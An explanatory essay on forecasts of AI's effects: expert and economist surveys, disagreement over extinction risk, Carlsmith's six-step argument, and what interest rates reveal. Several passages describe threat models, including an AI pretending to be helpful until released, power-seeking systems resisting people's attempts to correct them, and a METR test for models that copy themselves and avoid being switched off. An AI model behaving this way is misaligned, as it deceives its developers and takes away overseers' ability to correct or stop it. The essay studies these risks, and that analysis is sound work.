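The gaps between the columns don't measure the effect of deliberately speeding AI up, because part of every gap may reflect differences that already exist between a world headed for rapid progress and one headed for slow progress. For example, the median expert forecast cybercrime losses of $31 billion for 2026 in the rapid scenario and $25 billion in the slow one, although the scenarios describe AI in 2030. Rapid progress by 2030 can't cause crime in 2026, but if progress is going to be rapid, AI is probably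 already advancing quickly.

### Who would benefit, and who might step in

Many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered by AI would soon do much about tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because poverty and weak health systems keep people from getting treatments that already exist. More hopeful forecasters thought AI might reduce poverty itself. Many forecasters also expected gains in lifespan to go disproportionately to richer Americans.

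The growth forecasts suggest that rich countries would gain more than poor ones. Poorer countries have often grown by moving workers into more productive jobs, especially in manufacturing. Some panelists thought AI would prevent this kind of growth, and that robots would let rich countries bring factories home.

A smaller disaster might come well before any catastrophe. If an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage were to happen by 2050, experts gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035, which implies an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035. They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Some panelists expected such a disaster to serve as a warning and lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European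 Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

### Why forecasts of life satisfaction hardly move

The life satisfaction figures come from the Cantril ladder, on which people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). The world average has barely changed in more than a decade. For 2040, the median forecast was between about 5.5 and 5.6 for most groups and scenarios, and no group's median exceeded 6.1 in any scenario.

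Panelists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the global score much. Some thought the new wealth would not be widely shared, or that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose". In the spring survey, 68.4% of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

A flat score could also mean that the ladder is bad at detecting improvement. If people's idea of the best possible life becomes more ambitious as they get richer and healthier, their score may stay the same even though they would hate to go back. The panel's forecasts of how much people will value AI fit this explanation. The median expert estimated that American chatbot users would want an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress was rapid. A minority of heavy users pushes up that average, so it does not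 describe a typical person. Some of the medical gains in the table may also not affect how people feel until after 2040.

### Combining the scenarios into one risk

The conditional forecasts can give a rough overall risk of catastrophe by 2050. In 2025, LEAP's experts on average put 28% on slow progress and 23% on rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. Slow progress carries a 1% risk and rapid progress a 5% risk. If moderate progress is only as dangerous as slow progress, the total is:

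0.28 × 1% + 0.49 × 1% + 0.23 × 5% = 1.9%

If moderate progress is as dangerous as rapid progress, the total is:

0.28 × 1% + 0.49 × 5% + 0.23 × 5% = 3.9%

The overall risk is therefore between about 2% and 4%, and almost all of that range comes from the moderate scenario. Changing the odds of each scenario makes less difference. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed gave slow, moderate and rapid progress average chances of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14%, which would put the overall risk between 1.6% and 3.5%.

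Strictly speaking, medians can't be combined this way, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Imagine three experts who think that only rapid progress could cause a catastrophe:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if progress is rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Second expert | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Third expert | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
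| Median | 20% | 10% | 1.2% |

Multiplying the medians in the first two columns gives 2%, but the median overall risk is 1.2% and the mean is 3.4%. Calculating each person's overall risk before taking the median avoids this discrepancy. The institute similarly calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century for each respondent before taking the median. The median expert attributed about 67% of the risk to AI if progress was rapid and about 30% if it was slow.

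### The dispute over the scenario question

The 28% and 23% in the calculation are also weak because the institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI, rather than how probable each scenario was. It nevertheless reported a 23% "chance" of rapid progress when it published the results in November 2025.

One of two objections from a reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* was that the scenario that fits best may not fit closely. AI could be closest to the rapid scenario and still be unable to write a prizewinning novel. Someone who expected AI to stay at its 2025 level would have to choose the slow scenario, even without expecting the robots it describes.

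The more serious objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning. Two panelists could both answer 23% while expecting very different futures. One might be sure that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case, which 23% of the panel will call rapid. The other might see a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone will call them rapid, and a 77% chance of changes that nobody will call rapid.

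The institute chose the odd wording so that it could score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about how much AI has progressed, but the institute can survey the panel that December and count the answers. It accepted the criticism and corrected the paper and the launch post, which now give 23% as the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid". Nobody knows how many respondents noticed the distinction, and some may have given a probability anyway.

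This dispute weakens the overall figure of 2% to 4% but not the table of harms and benefits. The table's forecasts assume that a scenario has happened, so they don't depend on how likely it was. Karger and colleagues used the same three scenarios and did collect probabilities, asking how likely a panel of experts was to choose each one as the best match.

### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers to correct for this.

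These are the median forecasts for the United States around 2050:

| | Recent figure | Economists, no scenario assumed | Economists, rapid progress | AI experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment rate | About 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
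| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

The small rise in unemployment is misleading on its own, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Under rapid progress, economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall by about seven percentage points. They expected part of that fall even with slow progress, mainly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the total fall to AI, equivalent to about 10 million lost jobs.

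In these forecasts, the typical household gets richer while the gap between it and the richest households widens. Economists expected rapid AI progress to reduce US life satisfaction only slightly. It was 6.72 in 2024, and their median forecast for 2050 was 6.7 with slow progress and 6.5 with rapid progress.

Economists forecast 3.5% annual growth if AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, which many technologists would find surprisingly low. The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, spread slowly and unevenly. If AI made the economy 50% larger than it would otherwise have been over ten years, it would add about 4.1 percentage points to annual growth. Over 40 years, the same gain would add only one point, which matches the economists' forecast of an increase from 2.5% to 3.5%.

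Economists also expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of the gains. Shortages of electricity, chips and data centres could limit how much work AI does, however capable it is. Some thought rapid progress could itself hold back growth if it led to social unrest or drove many people out of work.

The economists' rapid forecast has annual growth about one percentage point higher than their forecast with no scenario assumed. Karger and colleagues calculate that this would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050. Growth would be close to the 1951–1973 average of about 4% a year, and because the population is growing more slowly now, growth per person could be higher than it was then.

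The weakest part of the economists' reasoning is the comparison with earlier technologies. In the rapid scenario, AI does research and can run a company, so it could help improve AI and work out how businesses should use it, which electricity could not do. Some economic models imply that growth would feed on itself if AI automated both production and research, and economists have discussed rates of around 30% a year. There has never been such a technology, so we can't tell from history whether the usual delays would apply. No group's median forecast in the survey was close to 30%, but the economists were much less certain about the effects of rapid progress than their median suggests. Their pooled forecasts gave about a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 8.4% a year, and at least a one-in-ten chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force by 2050.

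## Why do well-informed forecasters disagree about the danger?

Forecasters who have read the same arguments can still differ by more than a hundredfold on the chance that AI will destroy humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for the reasons in the XPT in 2022 and in a 2023 follow-up with 22 people it chose because they disagreed.

### The tournament that failed to persuade

The XPT's organizers wanted participants to change one another's minds. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months. They competed in teams for money and had incentives to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. As Scott Alexander described the plan in *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction should have led them to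 good shared answers.

That didn't happen. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts:

| Caused by AI, by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for other extinction risks, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI. The two groups were closer on near-term progress. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. Both forecasts were too late, and a five-year difference can hardly explain an eightfold gap in their extinction estimates.

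Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the continued disagreement, which would be puzzling among ideal reasoners, is easier to understand if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts only about the long run, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The difference between short-run and long-run forecasts is weak evidence, since anyone who thinks the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet would also make ordinary short-run forecasts. The overestimate of other participants' worry is harder to explain that way.

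Alexander suspected a simpler reason, that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and that a few months of discussion, which also had to cover a dozen other subjects, was too little. The follow-up tested this.

### Eight weeks of argument

For the sceptical group, the institute picked 11 people who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained themselves well. Nine were superforecasters. For the concerned group, it picked 11 AI safety researchers and generalists whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

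Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarize the other's view. The sceptics also did assigned reading and questioned AI risk specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

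Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

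Even at the end, every sceptic gave a lower forecast than every member of the concerned group. Forecasts had moved only slightly, and little of that movement came from debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason forecasters disagree. In a final survey, each side's list of the other's best arguments was similar to the other side's own list. But someone can summarize an argument without appreciating its strength, and three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group.

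This kind of stubbornness is common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done joint projects with their intellectual opponents whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What would change their minds?

The participants' main job was to find *cruxes*, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20%, and would go up to 30% if a certain event happened by 2030 and down to 15% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent only if the forecaster gives the event a one-in-three chance:

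1/3 × 30% + 2/3 × 15% = 20%

The forecaster should expect the forecast to move by about 6.7 percentage points (1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 5). If the event had only a 1% chance and would still raise the forecast to 30%, the expected movement would be 0.2 points, so a shocking but very unlikely event is a poor crux.

Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version of this measure, because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. It treats the uncertainty in a probability *p* as

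H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

and scores a crux by how much its answer would reduce that uncertainty on average. In the example, uncertainty falls from 0.500 to an average of 0.485. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce it to zero, so this crux is worth 3% as much as a perfect crystal ball.

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four of them. For the median concerned participant, their own most informative question was about 5% as informative as knowing the outcome would be. For the median sceptic, it was about 10%.

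A crux that informs both sides need not bring them together, so the researchers also calculated how far each answer would narrow the gap between every possible pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The best question was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. These are the forecasts of the pair in the middle of the ranking:

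| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current risk estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The sceptic gave the finding a 15% chance and the concerned participant gave it 31.5%. With a combined chance of 22%, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale, the question removes about 5% of the disagreement.

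The pair would disagree more if METR found the abilities. On average, they converge because the concerned participant would become less worried if years passed without such a finding. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities, but gave this only a 1% chance of happening. In any case, low forecasts limit expected movement, because someone at 0.1% cannot give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% without contradicting themselves.

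Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. Neither the median sceptic nor the median concerned participant would change their forecast if US growth averaged 4% until 2030, or if the US government required tests of AI systems before release. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic would move only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant only from about 24% to 20%. Based on those forecasts, the mathematical results of 2026 should have changed the dispute very little.

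For each group, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. One sceptic explained that a change in these researchers' views was no reason to follow them, because they seemed to think very differently.

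These results rest on people's unstable guesses about how they would react. One question described two separate events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. After an hour's thought, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The researchers did not ask how people would react to several surprises together, so nobody knows how much of the gap a combination of cruxes would close.

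### How much of the spread lies between people?

A wide spread of forecasts can come from people who are each unsure, or from people who are each fairly sure of different things. The law of total variance separates the two. If *Y* is the quantity and *I* is a forecaster picked at random, then

V(Y) = E[V(Y | I)] + V(E[Y | I])

The total variance of a group's combined forecast is the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance between different people's central forecasts. If one person expects growth of 2% and another expects 4%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point, both terms equal 1 and disagreement accounts for half the total.

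Across all the questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes 49% of the variation to individual forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them. Some questions produced wide disagreement. For example, the top quarter of experts expected drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

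In the 2026 survey of economists and AI experts, the split depends on the subject and the date:

| Forecast for the United States | Within each person | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% |
| Economic growth, 2050 | 73% | 27% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2030 | 86% | 14% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 48% | 52% |

Disagreement among forecasters accounted for a larger share of the variation in forecasts for later dates, and this increase was largest for forecasts about work. Uncertainty about whether AI progress will be rapid accounted for less than 6% of the variation in every forecast in the table.

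The same calculation would badly understate the disagreement about extinction. If half of a panel said 0.12% and half said 20%, the average would be about 10%, and the variance of a yes-or-no event with that probability is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Disagreement would contribute only 11% of that variance, even though one half of the panel puts the danger more than 160 times as high as the other. Most of the variance would remain if everyone agreed on 10%, because a 10% chance leaves the outcome uncertain. LEAP's even split is therefore a poor measure of how deeply people disagree over catastrophe.

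### Which explanations fit the evidence?

The best-supported explanation is that the two sides expect change at very different speeds once AI becomes powerful. Both sides expect powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group also gave a median 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap.

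Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and a delay before new systems came into wide use. The concerned group expected human-level AI to speed up its own development and to act on the world through people and computer networks, without waiting for robots.

The definition of disaster also matters a great deal, and so does the deadline:

| Outcome | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
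|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Any of several very bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the same outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The "very bad outcomes" are extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their lives below 4 out of 10. With these included, the gap by 2100 shrinks from more than 160-fold to less than fivefold. Over a thousand years it nearly disappears, though nobody has a record of forecasting that far ahead. Part of the original gap came from a strict definition of existential catastrophe, which would have excluded an AI that seized power but left a few million people alive in a booming economy. But answers to the 60% question show that forecasters disagree about much more than whether a few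 people would survive.

The groups also start from different base rates. Sceptics start from humanity's long survival and the usual slowness of change, while the concerned group starts from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. One concerned participant pointed out that this leads sceptics to multiply the probabilities of the steps to extinction, and the concerned group to multiply the probabilities of the steps to survival. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance given the ones before, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance, humanity survives with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and the risk is 27%. Both calculations are correct, but the groups disagree about which outcome requires the long chain of events, and a question that resolves by 2030 will rarely settle that.

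In one respect, trust in society's response is the explanation with the most direct support, because participants changed their forecasts over it. It was the reason for half of the concerned group's reductions. Sceptics already assumed that people would notice early harm and act on it. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, because of its cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

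One plausible but untested explanation is that people with different views end up in each group. AI safety attracts people who are already worried, and superforecasters earned their title on short-term questions, where predicting slow change is usually right. Members of each group then spend their time among people who reason as they do, which would fit the finding that both groups would rather follow their own peers. But the concerned group's views could also come from knowing more about AI, and no study has separated the two explanations. The institute also chose these groups for their disagreement, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how divided forecasters are in general.

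### Should a forecaster move towards the average?

The theoretical case for moving towards the other side's view comes from the mathematician Robert Aumann. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, he proved that ideal reasoners cannot disagree if they start with identical beliefs, know each other's conclusions, and know each other to be rational. But the sceptics and the concerned group start with different beliefs, so the theorem doesn't require either side to give way.

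A more practical argument for giving the other side's estimate some weight applies mainly to the sceptics. Anyone who stays at 0.1% must give the concerned group's 20% less than one chance in 200 of being right, since 0.5% × 20% is already 0.1%, and that is a lot of confidence to have in one's own side of an unresolved debate. If each side gave the other's estimate a 5% chance of being right, the sceptics would move from 0.1% to about 1.1%, while the concerned group would move only from 20% to 19%.

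One objection is that any group could raise everyone else's estimates by confidently naming a large number. The weight given to a group's forecast has to depend on some reason to trust the group. Track records don't provide one here, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the XPT's resolved questions.

Nor is there a single average to move towards. These are three ways of combining the final forecasts:

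| Method | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| Mean of all 22 participants | 12% |
| Median of all 22 participants | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of the odds, using the two group medians | 1.7% |

Very low forecasts reduce the geometric mean much more than the ordinary mean. All three results depend on the institute's decision to recruit equal numbers of sceptics and concerned participants. If there were nine sceptics for every concerned participant, and the average forecast within each group were the same, the mean would be 2.8%.

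*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues against expressing this kind of doubt as a single probability, because the doubt comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. Its example is a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The known facts support a 1/6 chance of rolling a star, but the chance could be as high as 4/6, and a decision-maker may need both numbers. A range of about 0.1% to 20% describes this panel's estimates of the danger from AI better than any of its averages.

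A forecaster with no special reason to trust either side should probably be well above 0.1%, since a forecast that low requires near-certainty that the concerned group is wrong. How far above is a matter of judgment, and the exact figure may not matter much for some decisions. One of the sceptics considered both a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity "too damn high", and so thought governments should respond to them in the same way.

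## Why is it so hard to say whether the transition will go well or badly?

Forecasters of transformative AI face *deep uncertainty*, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines as a situation where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes. A car insurer, by contrast, faces ordinary risk. It can't tell which of its customers will crash this year, but it can estimate how many will from its records of similar drivers.

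AI meets all three conditions. Forecasters disagree about how strongly AI will speed up its own development, their estimates of the risk of extinction differ more than a hundredfold, and some would welcome futures that others dread. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel consider disputes about how a system works, and about the probabilities themselves, more important and harder to handle than uncertainty that probabilities can express. *Managing deep uncertainty* says that people in this position can list plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood or importance.

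Deep uncertainty doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. Anyone who puts the odds at fifty-fifty needs a reason for that estimate, as they would for any other probability.

### Reasons the direction is unclear

The insurer's method fails for AI because no past event is similar enough to serve as a record. Analysts extend trends in deaths from terrorism, but *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, argues that AI has caused too few deaths for a good trend line, and that any result would probably be a tiny chance of extinction that applied only to today's AI.

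Every event is new in some respect, yet forecasters do well on many of them. No country had ever left the eurozone when Greece seemed likely to in 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that one could still compare the case with failed negotiations, or with countries leaving other international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reply that the comparisons available for AI are much looser. The industrial revolution may help forecasters predict how technology changes an economy, but not whether developers would lose control of a superintelligence, which the worst outcomes mostly depend on.

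Even if we knew exactly what AI will be able to do, we would still be unsure of its effects, because people can use the same abilities to develop cures or carry out attacks. For this reason, experts on the LEAP panel expected rapid progress to reduce deaths from disease while increasing cybercrime and the risk of catastrophe. The benefits and harms may not cancel out. Defenders can use AI to find software flaws before attackers do, and Sarma and colleagues suggest judging a new capability by whether it shifts the balance between attack and defence. That balance could differ between fields, since a software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it.

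Developers also cannot yet verify an advanced system's objectives. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains that current training searches for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, but doesn't let developers understand the systems' objectives or control them directly. A system that wants to help and one that pretends to help until its developers release it might pass the same tests. If both are sure to pass, the results can't help developers tell which one they have built.

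Carlsmith also gives the best reply to this worry. A system can pretend successfully only if it cares about being released, gains enough from it, and never gets caught. A system can also be safe without perfect aims if it behaves acceptably in the situations it meets. Developers can help by limiting its abilities and monitoring its work. But tight limits also make a system less useful, so a company that imposes them may lose customers to one that doesn't.

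Rapid progress leaves less time to correct mistakes. If a law takes two years to pass and AI time horizons double every seven months, the first models it covers will handle tasks about 11 times as long as the models its drafters studied could. If horizons double every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, the factor is about 100. AI could also speed up the correction of mistakes by helping researchers test models and repair faults. It would do less to speed up elections, court cases and treaty negotiations, which depend on people agreeing.

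Forecasts can also change the events they describe. For example, the risk of a disaster might be 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act, and they might act only when forecasters put the risk above 10%. Any published forecast above 10% would then prompt action and lower the risk to 5%, while any forecast of 10% or less would leave the risk at 20%, so no forecast could be right. Forecasts of rapid progress can also encourage that progress. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist, says that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars in the belief that another industrial revolution is coming soon.

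Forecasters could publish both estimates of the risk, 20% without action and 5% with it. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts, because a government can't tell from the 20% alone whether its choices would make any difference. But a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that "without action" means much for AI. An astronomer can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming nobody will try to deflect it, whereas AI exists only because people build it, and making it controllable is part of making a product that works.

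Some of the most useful evidence is private, including the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Companies have little reason to publish first, since their figures could help competitors or attract regulators. But publication might resolve less of the disagreement than outsiders hope. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

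Even people who agreed on what would happen might disagree about whether it was good. Almost everyone prefers cures to extinction, but many forecasts describe something in between. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed, for instance, expected rapid progress to make the typical American household richer, but the country more unequal and people slightly less satisfied with their lives. Carlsmith also asks whether humans should keep all the power. He thinks it might eventually be right to share it with AI systems, especially if they are conscious, provided that people freely choose to.

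### The case for a good outcome and the case for a bad one

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is subtitled "How AI could transform the world for the better". As Anthropic's chief executive, he has a financial interest in people believing this, although by 2026 he was also calling for slower development.

If progress is rapid, LEAP's median expert expects people to live much longer and puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that very fast growth would create so much wealth that governments might share some of it and leave everyone better off, though he had no clear picture of how.

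Hopeful forecasters also expect society to adapt in stages. If AI spreads as gradually as in Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" account, people will learn from small failures how to prevent large ones. Even Carlsmith, who is worried, expects a good number of these warnings before any very damaging failure. He adds that market pressure, regulation and self-interest give companies and governments strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But adaptation takes time, and a long run of minor, fixable accidents might show only that the systems were too weak to do much harm.

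The case for a bad outcome begins with the fact that humans control the world largely because they can plan, learn and cooperate. Carlsmith argues that building agents much better at these things is "playing with fire". Power usually helps an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are, so an agent with the wrong goals would have a reason to take power and to keep humans from taking it back. People trying to correct the mistake could therefore face deliberate resistance, which is not among the difficulties of cleaning up nuclear contamination.

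Carlsmith expects the least responsible developers to use risky systems first, and their competitors to follow for fear of being left behind. He is pessimistic about international cooperation, given the record on climate change. He also points out that most of the harm from a disaster would fall on future generations, whom no company has to compensate.

Some writers support this case by comparing humans with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, people can shape the AI systems they build in a way that chimpanzees could not shape human evolution.

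The optimistic and pessimistic cases both allow for serious accidents before any final disaster, but they differ on how people would respond. After such an accident in 2028, for example, governments might agree on rules that prevent a worse one, or each company might conclude that its own system was safer than the one that failed.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith also quantified his worry by writing the argument as six claims about the world by 2070 and giving each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true. The argument is about AI systems that are better than the best humans at some activities that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would involve.

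| Claim | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
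| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result, about 5%, is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could confidently choose between 30%, 40% and 50% for the third claim, yet differences of that size across all five probabilities change the result more than sixfold.

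Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. A reader who took the first two claims as certain and kept Carlsmith's other figures would raise the estimate to 9.9% without becoming more pessimistic about safety.

Breaking an argument into steps can bias the answer downwards. People are reluctant to give any claim a probability close to 100%, so each extra step tends to lower the overall probability. They may also fail to properly imagine a world where the earlier claims are true. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, the next failure might be more likely than it seems today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith replies that asking for one overall number can bias the answer upwards, because it hides how many things have to happen. To check himself,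 he also restated the argument with fewer steps, and as a case for things going well.

A separate objection is that there may be many independent routes to disaster, and the calculation covers only one. Carlsmith accepts that 5% is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. Someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, for example, without the strong incentives in the second claim. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His figure also leaves out every other kind of AI catastrophe. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a 14% chance of at least one disaster, and five would give 23%.

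Real routes to disaster probably wouldn't be independent, though nobody knows how much they overlap. A government that could stop an AI from seizing power might also be good at keeping AI away from terrorists, so a world that avoided one danger would tend to avoid the other. If three routes each had a 5% chance and always occurred together or not at all, the chance of at least one occurring would still be 5%.

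Carlsmith had broader doubts, because detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways their authors never considered, and because he mostly discussed AI risk with friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

### Why interest rates cannot settle the question

Bond investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so some economists have looked to interest rates for a better answer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula for the *real interest rate*, the rate after inflation:

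real rate = impatience + yearly extinction risk + (1/σ) × growth

Impatience is how much people prefer having things now to later. Growth is the yearly rise in what each person consumes, and σ measures how readily people shift their spending between years in response to interest rates. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save today. In both cases, fewer people are willing to lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

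These are some examples with σ set at 1 and impatience at 1%:

| What investors expect | Yearly extinction risk | Growth | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| A modest boom | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| A serious danger | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Explosive growth | 0% | 30% | 31% |

The second and third rows have the same interest rate, though one describes growing prosperity and the other a 26% chance of extinction within 15 years. A rise in rates could therefore indicate a large change without showing whether it was good or bad.

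Share prices are an unreliable guide to whether investors expect the transition to go well or badly. The prospect of extinction should lower them, since shares are worthless if everyone is dead, but Chow and colleagues find that expected growth can move them either way. Growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to work out what those profits are worth today.

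Interest rates are better evidence of whether investors expect an extreme future than of whether they expect a good or bad one. In March 2026, Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the 30-year real rate in the United States was 2.75%, high by recent standards but far below what 30% growth would imply. In their original online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested that rates were low either because transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or because markets were badly wrong about it.

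Low real interest rates are weaker evidence against extinction risk. By the formula, a 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the rate. Estimates of the underlying US real rate have risen by about one point since 2020 for reasons economists still dispute, so even a risk this large could easily go unnoticed. Halperin thinks even a rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect.

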